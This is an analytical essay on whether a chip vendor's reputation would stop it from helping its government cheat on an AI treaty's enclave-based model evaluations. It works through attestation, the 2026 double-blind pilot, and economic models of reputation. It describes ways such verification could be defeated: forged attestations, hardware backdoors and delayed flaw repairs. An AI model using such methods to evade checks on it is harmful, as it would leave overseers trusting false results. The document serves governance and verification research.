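# Would a chip vendor's commercial reputation stop it from helping its government cheat on an AI agreement?

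## Why rival states would have to trust a chip vendor

Governments that sign an agreement on AI will want to check that the other side keeps it. This is difficult because they often need to inspect a model that its owner will not show to anyone. One proposed solution uses security features that chip companies already sell to cloud customers, but it requires both governments to trust the company that designed the chips, which is usually under the authority of one of them.

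Suppose two rival states, A and B, have agreed not to deploy AI models that could help someone build a biological weapon. A wants B to accept that its new model complies, and B has a set of questions to test it with. A won't share the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produced, because B could copy and use them, and B won't share its questions because A could train the model to pass them. So they run the test in a data center in A, inside a secure enclave (also called a "trusted execution environment"), a protected part of a chip whose contents the machine's operator should be unable to read or alter. The vendor, a company in A, designed the chips and issues the certificates that identify them as genuine. A is the vendor's home state, and B is the rival state that has to rely on its chips.

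Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, discuss tests of this kind with the United States and China in mind. They say a useful test has to examine the model A actually deploys, protect both sides' secrets, and measure the right thing. An enclave can help with the first two requirements, but it can't fix a badly designed test. If the enclave failed in A's favor, A could read B's questions and train its model against them, or show B a tamer model than the one it uses.

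### How attestation works

Anyone who runs a program on somebody else's computer has to worry that the operator could read the data or secretly run a different program instead. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how an enclave deals with each problem.

The chip encrypts everything an enclave keeps in memory so that the operator cannot read it. It generates a new key each time an enclave starts, holds the key in dedicated hardware that no software can read, and destroys the key when the enclave stops.

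Against the pretending there is attestation, a signed report from the chip stating which software it is running. In the case of A and B it would go like this:

1. In the factory, the vendor burns unique secret numbers into each chip. From these the chip derives a private key, which stays inside it, and a matching public key, which anyone may have. Only the private key can produce a signature that the public key will confirm.
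2. The vendor publishes a certificate for the chip's public key. The certificate is itself a signed statement, and it tells the world that this key belongs to a genuine chip.
3. As the machine starts up, each layer of software computes a hash of the next layer before handing over control. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and any change to the file changes the fingerprint.
4. State B sends a random number that it has never used before. The chip puts this number into a report together with the hashes and signs the whole. The random number prevents A from passing off an old report as a new one. The report also carries a public key that the enclave created at startup, so B can open an encrypted channel that ends inside this enclave and nowhere else.
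5. State B checks the signature on the report against the chip's certificate, then checks that certificate against the one above it, and so on up to the vendor's own root certificate. It also compares the hashes with the ones it expected. If everything matches, B sends its questions.

State A goes through the same checks before it releases the weights.

An AI model needs more than one kind of chip, so in practice there are two reports. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a current system in which an Intel processor supplies one report and the Nvidia graphics processor (GPU) beside it supplies the other. The GPU releases its encryption keys only after the chain of signatures is verified. Two years ago the technique was seriously limited in scale, and Scher and Thiergart could rely only on an enclave with a single GPU. In *NVIDIA Secure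 AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, the Nvidia engineers Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) describe enclaves of up to eight GPUs, with encrypted traffic between the GPUs on the newer Blackwell chips.

### The layers that outsiders cannot check

State B does not need to trust anybody for most of the software. The two states can publish the source code and ensure that everyone who compiles it gets the same file, bit for bit, and therefore the same hash. B can then rebuild the software itself, and Trask and colleagues point out that a single honest rebuilder who publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a substitution.

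Outsiders cannot rebuild the lowest layers of the stack and compare them, because vendors keep the source code closed. These layers are the processor's microcode, which translates program instructions into operations on the silicon, and the firmware of the small security processor that handles keys. Trask and colleagues accept that users have to trust the vendor here, and regard this as unavoidable because the same vendor's keys sign the attestation anyway. Those keys and that hardware make up the root of trust, which users cannot check for themselves and on which every other security claim rests.

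Nertney and Mandakolathur trace the chain of trust, layer by layer, to a root that can be "inherently trusted". They write that the owner of a machine, having started it up, has so far taken on faith that the hardware vendors "did the right thing", and they offer attestation as the way to confirm it. That is good advice for an honest vendor's customers, because attestation will detect outdated firmware loaded by a data center operator or a counterfeit card swapped in by a thief. It cannot detect cheating by the vendor, because the signature on the attestation report is valid only on the vendor's authority. A suspicious customer cannot use someone else's certificate instead, at least for the separate security chips that guard some of Nvidia's equipment, because NVIDIA (2026), in its documentation on device attestation, rules out certificates that do not descend from its own root.

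State B's experts could try to inspect the hardware themselves. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describes experiments that outside researchers ran on Nvidia's GPU enclaves to work out how they function. It concludes that the proprietary design, its complexity and the lack of public specifications hinder a thorough security check. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) argues that even an auditor with access to the vendor's factories would only shift the problem, because everyone else would then have to trust the auditor. State A's officials cannot rebuild the closed layers either, but they can ask the vendor for help and have ways to put pressure on it to agree.

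Using chips from a company in B would give A the same problem, because A would have to run its most valuable model on hardware designed by the other side's vendor. A neutral party might oversee the test, but *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) judges that an institution all major powers would trust is extremely hard to find or create, and proposes an openly published chip mechanism instead. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates that mechanism as still needing research and development. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) offers a more modest idea, in which a verifier chosen by the states might take over the vendor's usual power to approve what runs on a chip. That would help with approvals but would not change the closed firmware or the silicon.

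### The double-blind pilot of 2026

A test similar to the one between A and B has already taken place, among parties on good terms. On August 27, 2026, Google announced what *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes as the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary frontier-class model. The testers could not see the model, and the model's owner could not see the test. Trask and colleagues give the technical details.

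In 2024 the AI company Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute tried an earlier version of the method without putting any secrets at risk. They used GPT-2, a model anyone can download, and five rows of a public biology dataset. The 2026 pilot used a model and test questions that were actually secret. Google supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of its smaller commercial models. MLCommons, an industry consortium that maintains benchmarks, supplied questions from the reserve set of its AILuminate safety benchmark, which no model had ever processed. The questions covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that audits AI systems, encrypted the questions, decrypted the model's answers and graded them. Singapore's AI safety institute then ran its own private questions about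 harmful content in a Singaporean setting.

The machine was rented in Google's cloud and had an Nvidia H100 GPU and an Intel processor. PySyft, a program by the nonprofit OpenMined, managed the exchange. Each side submitted its code and data, and nothing ran until both had approved it. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither tester could see Gemini's weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the questions or answers. The encryption reduced computing speed by less than 5%. Trask and colleagues found that most of the effort now went into legal work and code review rather than the hardware.

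The Singapore run is perhaps the nearest thing so far to the interstate case, since a government body tested a foreign company's model on hardware from that company's own country. But it still relied on a lot of goodwill. Google could not remove all of its proprietary code from the model in time, so the testers had to accept some software they could not inspect; AVERI knew this and agreed. Outsiders could not reproduce the individual builds of the operating system inside the enclave, because making one requires private signing keys. Google also owned the model and ran the computer, and its own services signed and verified the attestation report used to check both. Trask and colleagues list all of this as work still to do. The compromises look reasonable for a pilot where the main concern was test questions accidentally leaking into training data, but State B could not accept them.

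### When the adversary is the vendor's own government

Trask and colleagues write that, with an enclave, the cloud provider and the hardware manufacturer would have to work together to cheat a user. The user can then be very confident, provided that the two companies "have insufficient incentives to collude against them", so the system still requires some trust.

In the pilot, it was easy to believe that the chip vendors wouldn't help Google cheat. Nvidia would have gained almost nothing by helping Google see a few hundred or a few thousand safety questions, and it sells the same chips to customers who would have been furious. Intel was in the same position. These are separate companies with different shareholders, and at least two of them would have had to conspire for a trivial gain.

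Most of that reasoning fails when a government is behind the cheating. State A's law binds both the vendor and the company that runs the data center, so the government can approach each separately and the two companies don't need to strike a bargain. The potential gain is also much larger. A benchmark score brings some good publicity, while a hidden breach of a treaty on advanced AI could bring a lasting military advantage. A government can also offer a company more than another company can, including contracts, protection and relief from an investigation. Gloria Z, writing as a fellow of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's technical governance program, similarly says that commercial enclaves are designed for a dishonest operator who wants to cut corners, whereas a treaty's designers have to assume a nation-state with large intelligence services and leverage over hardware vendors.

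Using chips from two companies helps less when both are based in the same country. Nvidia, Intel and Google are all American, so every company that could have broken the secrecy in the pilot was under one government. Gloria Z considers it likely unacceptable for a treaty to rely only on vendors headquartered in a single country. Defenders of the arrangement usually reply that a vendor with customers all over the world would not risk its sales to do its government a favor.

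Even if that reply is right, it covers only cheating that needs the vendor's help. State A has the machines in its own building and can attack them for as long as it likes. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, Nvidia's enclaves are not meant to defend against sophisticated physical attacks. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing AI chips could withstand a well-funded state, partly because the chips have not had the years of hostile testing that would justify confidence. Ansari sees a substantial but narrowing gap between the attestation that companies sell today and attestation that would withstand a government with physical access. He suggests aiming for hardware that shows when someone has tampered with it, in the spirit of nuclear inspections, because tamper-proof hardware is too much to ask. If A can break the enclave unaided, B will get a false result even if the vendor is loyal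 to its customers.

### Three forms of complicity

Here, a vendor is complicit if it knowingly helps its home state deceive the rival state, whether it volunteers the help, sells it, or is legally compelled to give it. A government can also steal a vendor's keys or place an agent on its staff. The damage to the rival state would be the same, but a vendor that doesn't know what is happening can't weigh the risk to its reputation.

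A vendor could help its government cheat by vouching for false attestations, building in a weakness, or keeping quiet about a weakness it already knows of. These methods differ in what the company must do and how many employees must know. Nobody outside the vendors can count those employees, so the figures below are illustrative guesses, useful mainly for comparing the three methods.

A false attestation can pass as genuine because a signature shows only that somebody had the right key. Gloria Z explains that anyone who holds a chip's key, or has the power to certify a new one, could in principle produce a valid report about any software without possessing the chip. State B would run every check correctly and wrongly believe that the agreed program was running. The company could deceive a single target on a single day, without altering any product or changing what other customers receive.

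The people who would have to know about the cheating are those who control the certifying keys and whoever in management gives the instruction. NVIDIA's documentation for the switch units in its data center systems, for example, describes a root authority for the whole company, an intermediate authority at headquarters, and issuing authorities for each factory. Companies generally require several people to act together to use such keys, which raises the number a little. The total might still be between three and a dozen. Having many issuing authorities may even lower it, since a certificate from any of them leads back to the same root and the people at headquarters need not handle it.

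A backdoor, a deliberately hidden way round a product's security, requires far more from the vendor. Someone has to design it, get it through the company's own testing, and keep it hidden for as long as the product is in use. If it is in the silicon, the vendor has to commit to it years before anyone knows which chips the two states will use for which test. It would also normally affect every customer. Trask and colleagues find it reassuring that the lowest layer is identical for every user of the hardware, because a cloud operator then can't single out a victim. The vendor is less constrained than the operator because it writes and signs that layer, but a weakness in the standard product exposes banks, hospitals and the home state's own ministries along with B.

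The number of people who would have to know depends on how easily the weakness could pass for a mistake. If a small team could plant something that honest reviewers overlook, ten people might be enough. If testers and their managers had to ignore it, the secret would involve several dozen people, spread across departments and likely to change jobs. Other companies could also plant a weakness. Gloria Z points out that a chip's supply chain and manufacture are as hidden from users as its design, and a backdoor planted in the supply chain or during manufacture could defeat the enclave without the vendor's knowledge.

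Keeping quiet about a known weakness requires the least effort, because the weakness is already there. Enclaves have a long record of flaws. Ansari lists several attacks on Intel's older enclave technology, SGX, among them Foreshadow, Plundervolt and SGAxe, all discovered and published by outside researchers. Researchers who find such a flaw usually report it to the vendor privately and wait for a repair before they publish, so the vendor knows about the flaw before its customers do. A complicit vendor could tell its home state in the meantime and delay the repair.

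State B can defend against old flaws by refusing low-level firmware below a minimum version, since an attestation report includes the firmware's version. But B has to know where to set the minimum, and Gloria Z stresses that an auditor's verdict is only as reliable as the auditor's current knowledge of which versions are safe. Much of that knowledge comes from the vendor's own security notices.

Many employees would know about the flaw for innocent reasons, including the engineers who confirmed it, the team that writes the repair, and the staff who correspond with the researcher. Only those who knew why the repair was late would be part of the deception, and that could be two or three people, or one executive who told everyone else that another problem had priority. An investigator would find no forged certificate or planted code. But the home state could not choose what the flaw allowed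 or how long it lasted. Its own computers would have the same flaw, and any competent researcher, including one who worked for B, might find and publish it the following week.

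## The reputation argument and its arithmetic

The reputation argument is that a global vendor would not risk its sales to help its government cheat. Because this argument is about incentives, a rival state can accept it without believing that the vendor's managers are honest or care about the treaty.

In its strongest form it has five premises:

1. The vendor has much to lose. It makes large profits, expects to go on making them for many years, and earns a good part of them abroad.
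2. Complicity would probably come to light. Employees talk, researchers take chips apart, and the rival state's intelligence services have every reason to look.
3. Customers would then leave. Once they know that the vendor has deceived one user, they have no reason to believe its certificates.
4. The vendor is free to refuse. No law or threat forces it to help.
5. Its managers would weigh the loss above whatever the state offers or threatens. They treat damage to the company as damage to themselves, even if it comes after they have retired.

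If all five are true, the home state either doesn't ask the vendor for help or is refused. The argument fails if any one of them is false, however strong the others are. A vendor that is certain of keeping the secret won't be deterred even if it has a trillion dollars of future profit to lose, and a vendor whose customers can't buy elsewhere won't be harmed even if exposure is certain.

Vendors use a version of the argument themselves. In August 2025, when some American commentators and policymakers wanted chips that could be switched off remotely, Nvidia replied in *No Backdoors No Kill Switches No Spyware* that such features would "fracture trust in U.S. technology". This suggests that Nvidia sees backdoors as a commercial risk, but objecting to a public proposal is much easier than refusing a secret request from an intelligence service.

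### Future profit as a bond

Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, treated breaking the law as an economic choice. People commit an offense if they expect to be better off than they would be doing something else with their time. Becker wrote the value of an offense as

p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where Y is the gain, f is the punishment expressed in money, p is the chance of conviction, and U is how much the offender values a given sum. Raising either p or f makes the offense less attractive. For somebody who is indifferent to risk only the product of the two matters, so a 1% chance of losing $100 billion deters exactly as well as a 50% chance of losing $2 billion.

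People who like risk respond more to the chance of conviction, and people who dislike it respond more to the size of the punishment. Judges often say that certainty of detection deters criminals better than severity does, and Becker inferred from this that criminals tend to like risk. A chip company's board is probably more cautious than most criminals, so the size of the potential loss should deter it somewhat more than a risk-neutral calculation suggests, which strengthens the reputation argument.

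Becker also explained why a society might choose punishments that are rare but severe. Police and courts are expensive, and harsher sentences can look like a cheap substitute. The reputation argument relies on this kind of punishment, because the vendor could lose an enormous amount but nobody has organized the detection of cheating. One drawback Becker mentioned is that juries may be unwilling to convict when the sentence is very harsh. Customers who depend on a vendor may be similarly reluctant to punish it, since they can do so only by giving up its chips.

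In Becker's case a court imposes the penalty. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked what keeps a seller honest when there is no court and dissatisfied buyers can only stop buying. They assumed that managers want to maximize wealth and place no value on honesty for its own sake. They also assumed that buyers can't judge quality before they pay but tell each other everything afterwards, so a firm that cheats one buyer loses them all.

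Even this isn't enough to keep the firm honest. If competition has driven the price down to cost, the firm makes no profit on future sales, so it loses nothing when they stop. It will keep its promises only if the price is far enough above cost that the present value of its future profits exceeds the one-time gain from cheating. Klein and Leffler compare the extra that customers pay to "protection money". The future profit it creates works like collateral and makes up a vendor's reputational bond.

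Only value that the firm would permanently lose in a scandal counts as collateral. An expensive sign with the company's name on it counts because it would become worthless, while an office building doesn't because somebody else would buy it. A chip vendor's cash and whatever its patents would earn under another owner don't count either, so its stock market value overstates its collateral.

Several of their other results favor a big vendor. If customers who feel cheated over one product stop buying all the others too, a firm that cheats on any product risks the sales of its whole range. A growing firm also has more to lose, relative to what it could gain by cheating today, than one whose sales are flat. Rasmusen (2012), in *Leveraging of Reputation through Umbrella Branding*, extended the model and found that a firm can stretch its reputation across products only if it has a monopoly on at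 least one of them.

A dominant vendor might well satisfy Rasmusen's condition, but its monopoly also makes it hard for customers to leave. If it helped its government cheat, it might therefore lose a smaller share of its business than a vendor with less to lose.

### What happens when customers learn slowly or not at all

Klein and Leffler's buyers find out about cheating by the next time they buy. Carl Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1983, calculated what happens when they take longer. In the simplest version, a seller stays honest if

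price = cost of good quality + r × (cost of good quality − cost of the worst quality it could sell)

where r is the interest rate over the time it takes buyers to notice. Suppose that a good chip costs $100 to make and a shoddy one $60, and that interest is 10% a year (all of these numbers are illustrative). If buyers notice after one year, a premium of $4 a chip keeps the seller honest. If they notice after 15 years, the premium has to be about $127, which is more than the chip costs to make. If they have only a 5% chance of noticing each year, it has to be $80.

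According to Shapiro, the premium rises when production is infrequent, detection is slow, buyers are slow to change their minds, or the quality is hard to observe even after purchase. His example of the last condition is a safety feature. Attestation is similar, since a false report looks the same to the user as a true one. In a related paper, *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation* (1982), he concluded that reputation can work only imperfectly because it rewards quality with a lag.

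Ambiguous evidence creates a further difficulty. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2003) studies a long-lived seller who deals with a series of buyers, each of whom buys once. In its example, the seller earns 2 by treating a trusting buyer honestly, 3 by cheating a trusting buyer, and 1 by cheating a wary one. Buyers never see what the seller did, only a good or bad sign. Good signs are more common when the seller is honest, but either sign can follow either kind of conduct. Buyers also think the seller might be honest on principle.

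An unprincipled seller can profit for a while by imitating a principled one. But after a long run of good signs, buyers are so convinced that another bad sign hardly changes their opinion, and a small lapse does the seller almost no harm. The seller therefore lapses now and then, and the bad signs accumulate until buyers work out what sort of seller they have. Cripps and colleagues proved that when buyers see only imperfect signs of conduct, nobody can permanently maintain a reputation for acting against their immediate interest. If buyers could see everything, a reputation could last, because the first lapse would show them that the seller was unprincipled.

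The theorem concerns many small lapses over an unlimited time, whereas helping a government break a treaty would be one large lapse. If somebody published proof that the vendor had signed a false attestation, customers would know almost everything about what it had done. The theorem is more relevant to a security flaw that the vendor repaired three months late. After twenty good years, most customers would blame an overworked engineering team, and the vendor knows this. Cripps and colleagues suggest that a reputation lasts only if something keeps renewing customers' uncertainty about the seller's character. Customers might take a bad sign more seriously if they thought a new chief executive or a new government could have changed the company.

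### When a vendor would refuse

The premises combine into one condition. Suppose the home state asks the company's managers for help, and the managers care only about the company's money and are indifferent to risk.

If the managers refuse to help, the company bears a cost R, which might be a lost contract or an export license that is never granted. If they agree, it receives a reward B (a sum of money, not the State B of the earlier example), but there is a chance p that the help becomes public and the company loses a share s of its business. V is the present value of all the company's future profit. Since the loss comes later, the managers multiply it by a discount factor d = 1/(1 + i)^t, where t is the number of years until exposure and i is the yearly interest rate.

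Refusing is therefore worth −R, and helping is worth B − p × d × s × V. The vendor refuses if

p × d × s × V > B + R

The inequality puts into dollars the incentive to collude that Trask and colleagues had to assume was too small.

The table gives two illustrative cases, both with a vendor worth $1,000 billion and a discount rate of 10%.

| | Weak deterrence | Strong deterrence |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of exposure (p) | 5% | 50% |
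| Share of business lost (s) | 10% | 50% |
| Years until exposure | 15 | 2 |
| Discount factor (d) | 0.24 | 0.83 |
| Expected loss | about $1.2 billion | about $207 billion |

The expected loss is more than 170 times larger in one case than in the other, even though the vendor is the same size in both. The rival state can therefore infer very little from the vendor's size, which defenders of the argument usually emphasize, until it also has some idea of p, d and s.

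Suppose the state's rewards and threats are together worth $10 billion to the vendor. If exposure would come within two years and cost half the business, a 2.4% chance of exposure is enough to make the vendor refuse. If exposure would take 15 years and cost a tenth of the business, the chance has to be about 42%.

The weak case understates the expected loss for a growing vendor. Exposure in year 15 destroys profits from that year onward, and if profits grow by 5% a year, those later profits make up about half of the vendor's present value instead of a quarter. The expected loss rises from $1.2 billion to $2.5 billion, which wouldn't change many decisions.

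The cost of refusing matters more, because the vendor doesn't discount it or multiply it by a small probability. If a government could immediately and with certainty cut off a quarter of the vendor's business, refusing would cost the vendor $250 billion, more than the expected loss even in the strong case. If the law compels the vendor to help, R includes any legal penalties for refusing. A government can also reduce s by promising to replace lost customers with its own orders.

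The value of p also depends on how the home state chooses to cheat, and the state will look for the method that is least likely to be discovered. *ZTEE*, an essay on trustworthy hardware by the cryptocurrency research company Flashbots, points out that a malicious circuit is a physical object that somebody might find by inspecting the chip, whereas a compromised key is not necessarily detectable. The relevant p may therefore be the one for a false attestation known to a handful of employees, even if a backdoor in every chip would almost certainly be discovered.

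The condition also treats the managers and the company as a single actor. A chief executive who intends to leave in five years and sell all their shares would still be in office for a scandal that broke in year two, but has a personal d of zero for one that breaks in year 15. A long delay therefore weakens deterrence both because the company discounts the loss and because the people deciding may not be there to bear it.

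The vendor might also share the losses with the rest of its industry. Klein and Leffler note that when buyers can't tell which firm made a bad product, all the firms lose future sales, not only the guilty one. If a scandal led foreign customers to distrust American chips in general, as Nvidia's warning about "U.S. technology" implies, the complicit vendor would bear only part of the damage, and the rest would fall on companies that had no say in the decision.

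### What a clean report is worth to the rival state

The rival state sees an attestation report that passes every check, followed by a test result that looks fine. It has to decide how far to believe them without seeing the vendor's calculation.

Let c be the chance, in the rival state's opinion before the test, that the home state is cheating. Let q be the chance that a cheating home state has the vendor's help. Assume for now that the test always catches unaided cheating and that an honest state always passes. A clean report can then come from an honest state, with probability 1 − c, or from a cheating state with help, with probability c × q. By Bayes' rule, the chance of cheating after a clean report is

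cq / (cq + 1 − c)

In 1,000 such situations with c = 0.3 and q = 0.1, the home state would cheat in 300 and have help in 30 of those. The test would catch the other 270. That leaves 730 clean reports, 30 of them false, so the chance of cheating after a clean report is 4.1%.

| Chance that a cheating state has the vendor's help (q) | Chance of cheating after a clean report, if it was 30% before |
|---|---|
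| 0.01 | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 4.1% |
| 0.5 | 17.6% |
| 1 | 30% |

The test ranges from excellent when q is 0.01 to worthless when q is 1, and at 0.5 it still reduces the rival state's suspicion by almost half. A state might accept 4.1% for a limit on computing power but not for a ban on helping to design biological weapons, because the acceptable level depends on how much harm an undetected breach could do.

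The rival state has to estimate q from the refusal condition, but it knows few of the numbers in it. Suppose it believes the home state would always ask for help and would use rewards and threats worth $10 billion to the vendor. The vendor would then help in the weak case and refuse in the strong one. If the rival state thinks the two cases are equally likely, its q is 0.5, and a clean report still leaves a 17.6% chance of cheating.

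The chance of cheating is higher if other companies could help as well as the vendor. Scher and Thiergart write that states would need confidence that none of the many firms along the supply chain had introduced a weakness. Their examples include three American firms, Nvidia, Intel and the memory manufacturer Micron. Suppose that any one of these three could break the enclave alone and that each has an independent 5% chance of agreeing to do so. Then q is about 14%, and the chance of cheating after a clean report is 5.8%, compared with 2.1% if only one firm could do it. A government would presumably start with the firm that has the least to lose.

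The home state may also cheat successfully without the vendor's help. If it has a 20% chance of defeating the enclave on its own, the figure in the best row of the table rises from 0.4% to 8.2%, and reducing q further would hardly help. Running the test ten times wouldn't help much either if a single decision by the vendor covered all ten.

The formula also treats the home state's decision to cheat as separate from the vendor's decision to help. A careful home state would ask first and cheat only if the vendor agreed. In the 1,000 situations, it would then cheat in 30 and comply in 970. Every report would be clean, and the chance of cheating would be 3%. This is close to the earlier 4.1%, but the reports would no longer contain any information, because they would be clean whether or not the home state was cheating. The rival state's only reassurance would be its belief that the vendor usually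 refuses.

### One deception with very high stakes

Customers have fairly good reasons to rely on a vendor's reputation in ordinary business. In Klein and Leffler's model, a firm cheats by making its product more cheaply, so its gain depends on how much it sells. A higher price increases the gain from cheating but normally increases the value of staying honest by more. Klein and Leffler calculate that at a 5% interest rate, some price will keep the firm honest unless cheating would let it expand its output by more than 20 times what it would otherwise sell.

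A government's offer depends on what the deception is worth to the government, not on the vendor's sales. If the home state valued a hidden breach at $100 billion, it could pay the vendor in the weak case $5 billion, four times the expected loss, and still come out $95 billion ahead. In the strong case, even the full $100 billion would not persuade the vendor. A threat to withhold a license still might, because carrying it out can cost the company far more than it costs the government.

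Engineers apply a similar standard to hardware. Flashbots considers a system insecure once the reward for attacking it approaches the cost. The reward depends on what the chip is protecting, but the reputational bond, which is part of the cost, stays about the same. A chip can therefore be secure enough for a bank's records but not for a treaty.

The high stakes help the rival state in one way, because its intelligence services would search much harder for evidence of cheating than an ordinary customer would. But the same stakes may make the vendor's other customers less likely to leave. In Klein and Leffler's model, all customers abandon a cheating firm because each expects to be its next victim. But a hospital in Brazil could reasonably decide that a vendor that deceived one government about one AI treaty has no interest in deceiving hospitals.

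Reputation also restrains a vendor less when it expects few future sales. Klein and Leffler show that if everyone knows when a firm will close, no price keeps it honest in its final period, because it has no later sales to lose. Buyers expect this and stop paying for quality in the period before. The same reasoning applies to each earlier period, so the arrangement fails from the start. Uncertainty about the closing date can prevent this. A vendor won't usually know when its business will end, but its managers might think that war between the two states was close, or that whoever led in AI would soon decide which companies survived. Future sales would then matter little to them, possibly just when the home state most wanted to cheat.

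Klein and Leffler accept that a reputational bond does not work for some products. Their example is money, which costs almost nothing to print. An issuer can gain enormously by printing too much, so governments generally supply it themselves. A false attestation is also easy to sign and could be worth an enormous amount. Their other remedies are court-enforced contracts, government quality standards, and making the product yourself. The rival state could hardly count on the home state's courts or regulators to punish a deception the home state had ordered. If the rival state used chips from its own companies instead, the home state would face the same problem.

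## How much business is at stake, and with whom: the case of Nvidia

The reputation argument assumes that the vendor has a lot of future profit to lose and earns a good part of it abroad. Nvidia matters most here because it sells more AI chips than any other company, and an agreement between the United States and China would be hard to check without those chips. Its home state is the United States, so China would be the rival state.

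NVIDIA had revenue of $115.8 billion in the three months to October 25, 2026, of which $107.6 billion came from data centers. According to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026), a reprint of the company's announcement, revenue was 103% higher than a year before, and the gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of making the product, was 74.8%. Customers therefore paid about four times what the chips cost to make, a premium of about $87 billion in one quarter. Not all of that premium counts as a reputational bond, because it also has to pay for research and some of it would survive a scandal. Even a modest fraction would be one of the largest such bonds any company has ever had.

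Nvidia's business is also growing. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026) reports a forecast of $130 billion for the following quarter and growth of about 75% in the fiscal year that ends in January 2028. Common estimates give Nvidia 80% or more of the market for AI accelerators, the chips that train and run large models, though they usually leave out the chips that Google and Amazon design for their own data centers.

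It is harder to say how much of this money is foreign. Nvidia's annual report for the year to January 2025 sorts revenue by the address on the bill:

| Billing address | Revenue (billions) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $61.3 | 47% |
| Singapore | $23.7 | 18% |
| Taiwan | $20.6 | 16% |
| China, including Hong Kong | $17.1 | 13% |
| Elsewhere | $7.9 | 6% |

The American share of Nvidia's sales was probably well above the reported 47%. Many customers centralize their invoices in Singapore, but Nvidia shipped less than 2% of its sales there, and Taiwanese companies assemble servers that American companies then buy. Large cloud companies, most of them American, accounted for about half of data center revenue that year. Governments building national AI systems account for much less. In August 2025 Nvidia expected more than $20 billion from them in the fiscal year then under way, roughly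 a tenth of its revenue.

China's share of Nvidia's revenue was 26% in the year to January 2022, before the first American export limits on AI chips, and fell to 21%, 17% and 13% over the next three years. Sales to China still more than doubled in dollars over that period, because Nvidia's total revenue grew almost fivefold. Since then, sales to China have nearly disappeared from Nvidia's accounts. The $130 billion forecast excludes revenue from data center computing chips there.

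### Which customers would leave

If someone proved that Nvidia had signed a false attestation to help Washington deceive Beijing, its customers' reactions would depend on which government they operate under.

Chinese buyers would have the strongest reason to leave, but Nvidia has already lost most of their orders. American cloud companies, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, are subject to the same laws as Nvidia and hold government contracts too. The deception would have helped their country against its main competitor, and some of their executives might approve of it. Companies and governments in allied countries, such as Germany or Japan, would wonder whether the US government had done the same to them. So would buyers in countries aligned with neither the US nor China, such as India, Brazil or the Gulf states, and they have fewer ties to the US to make them forgiving.

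A customer can punish a vendor only if it still buys from the vendor and objects to what the vendor did. Chinese customers no longer buy from Nvidia, and American customers would not object to it helping their own government, so only Nvidia's sales to allies and non-aligned buyers seem to be at stake. If this is right, a rival state that looks at Nvidia's total revenue will overestimate the business at stake several times over.

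I think this view is close to the truth for direct sales, but it neglects that American cloud companies rent many of their chips to foreign customers. Microsoft, for example, earns about half of its revenue outside the United States. If a German bank stops trusting enclaves in an American cloud, the cloud company will buy fewer chips, even if its managers are patriotic. The cloud companies also have secrets to protect from each other and sometimes from their own government, and a vendor that forges one attestation has shown that it can forge others. Google and Amazon already have their own chips and could switch to them.

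Nvidia might also regain China as a customer. If the US and China reached an AI agreement, they might also relax the limits on trade in chips. In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the Chinese market for AI chips at about $50 billion a year. Nvidia would lose any hope of regaining that market if it were caught helping the US government cheat. However, this hope gives Nvidia a reason not to help only while its managers believe that both governments will let it sell.

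Allies, however, may punish Nvidia less reliably than the argument requires. Some of them share intelligence with the United States and would benefit from knowing what Beijing was hiding or from an American lead. Even a buyer that distrusts Nvidia completely, in Brazil for example, could keep ordering from it for lack of a good alternative. AMD, Intel, Google and Amazon are all American, so a buyer who fears the American government gains little by switching to them. The obvious alternative is China's Huawei, but a witness told the House of Representatives in January that China was unable to produce advanced chips at scale (FDD 2026).

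The numbers below are illustrative guesses, chosen to show which of these disagreements matter.

| Customers | Share of revenue | Share of those sales lost if Americans don't react | Share lost if Americans react slightly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival state | 0% | – | – |
| Home state | 60% | 0% | 10% |
| Allies | 25% | 20% | 20% |
| Non-aligned | 15% | 40% | 40% |
| Whole company | 100% | 11% | 17% |

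Losing 10% of its American orders would cost Nvidia as much as losing 40% of its non-aligned orders, because the American group is four times larger. It is therefore a mistake to leave out the home state's customers, even if they would hardly react. But both totals are well below the 50% that a vendor lost in the strong case of the refusal condition, and closer to the 10% it lost in the weak case.

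A chip shortage would reduce these losses further. While there is a backlog of orders, Nvidia can sell the chips from a canceled order to the next customer, so a boycott by a tenth of its customers would cost it almost nothing. Nvidia may be in this position, since it expects to grow by 75% in a year. If so, its growth increases the future business it could lose but also delays the loss.

### The summons over the H20

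For more than a year the American and Chinese governments have each publicly doubted Nvidia's loyalty. The dispute has produced no evidence of a backdoor, but it reveals something about how candid the company is and how much it depends on each government.

Nvidia designed the H20, a weaker chip, to sell in China within American export limits. The US government began requiring a license for it anyway in April 2025, then told Nvidia in July that it would grant the licenses. On July 31 the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet and data security, summoned the company to explain what it called backdoor risks in the H20. The regulator cited American lawmakers who wanted to make advanced chips trackable. It also cited American experts who had supposedly said that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature, but it published no technical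 evidence.

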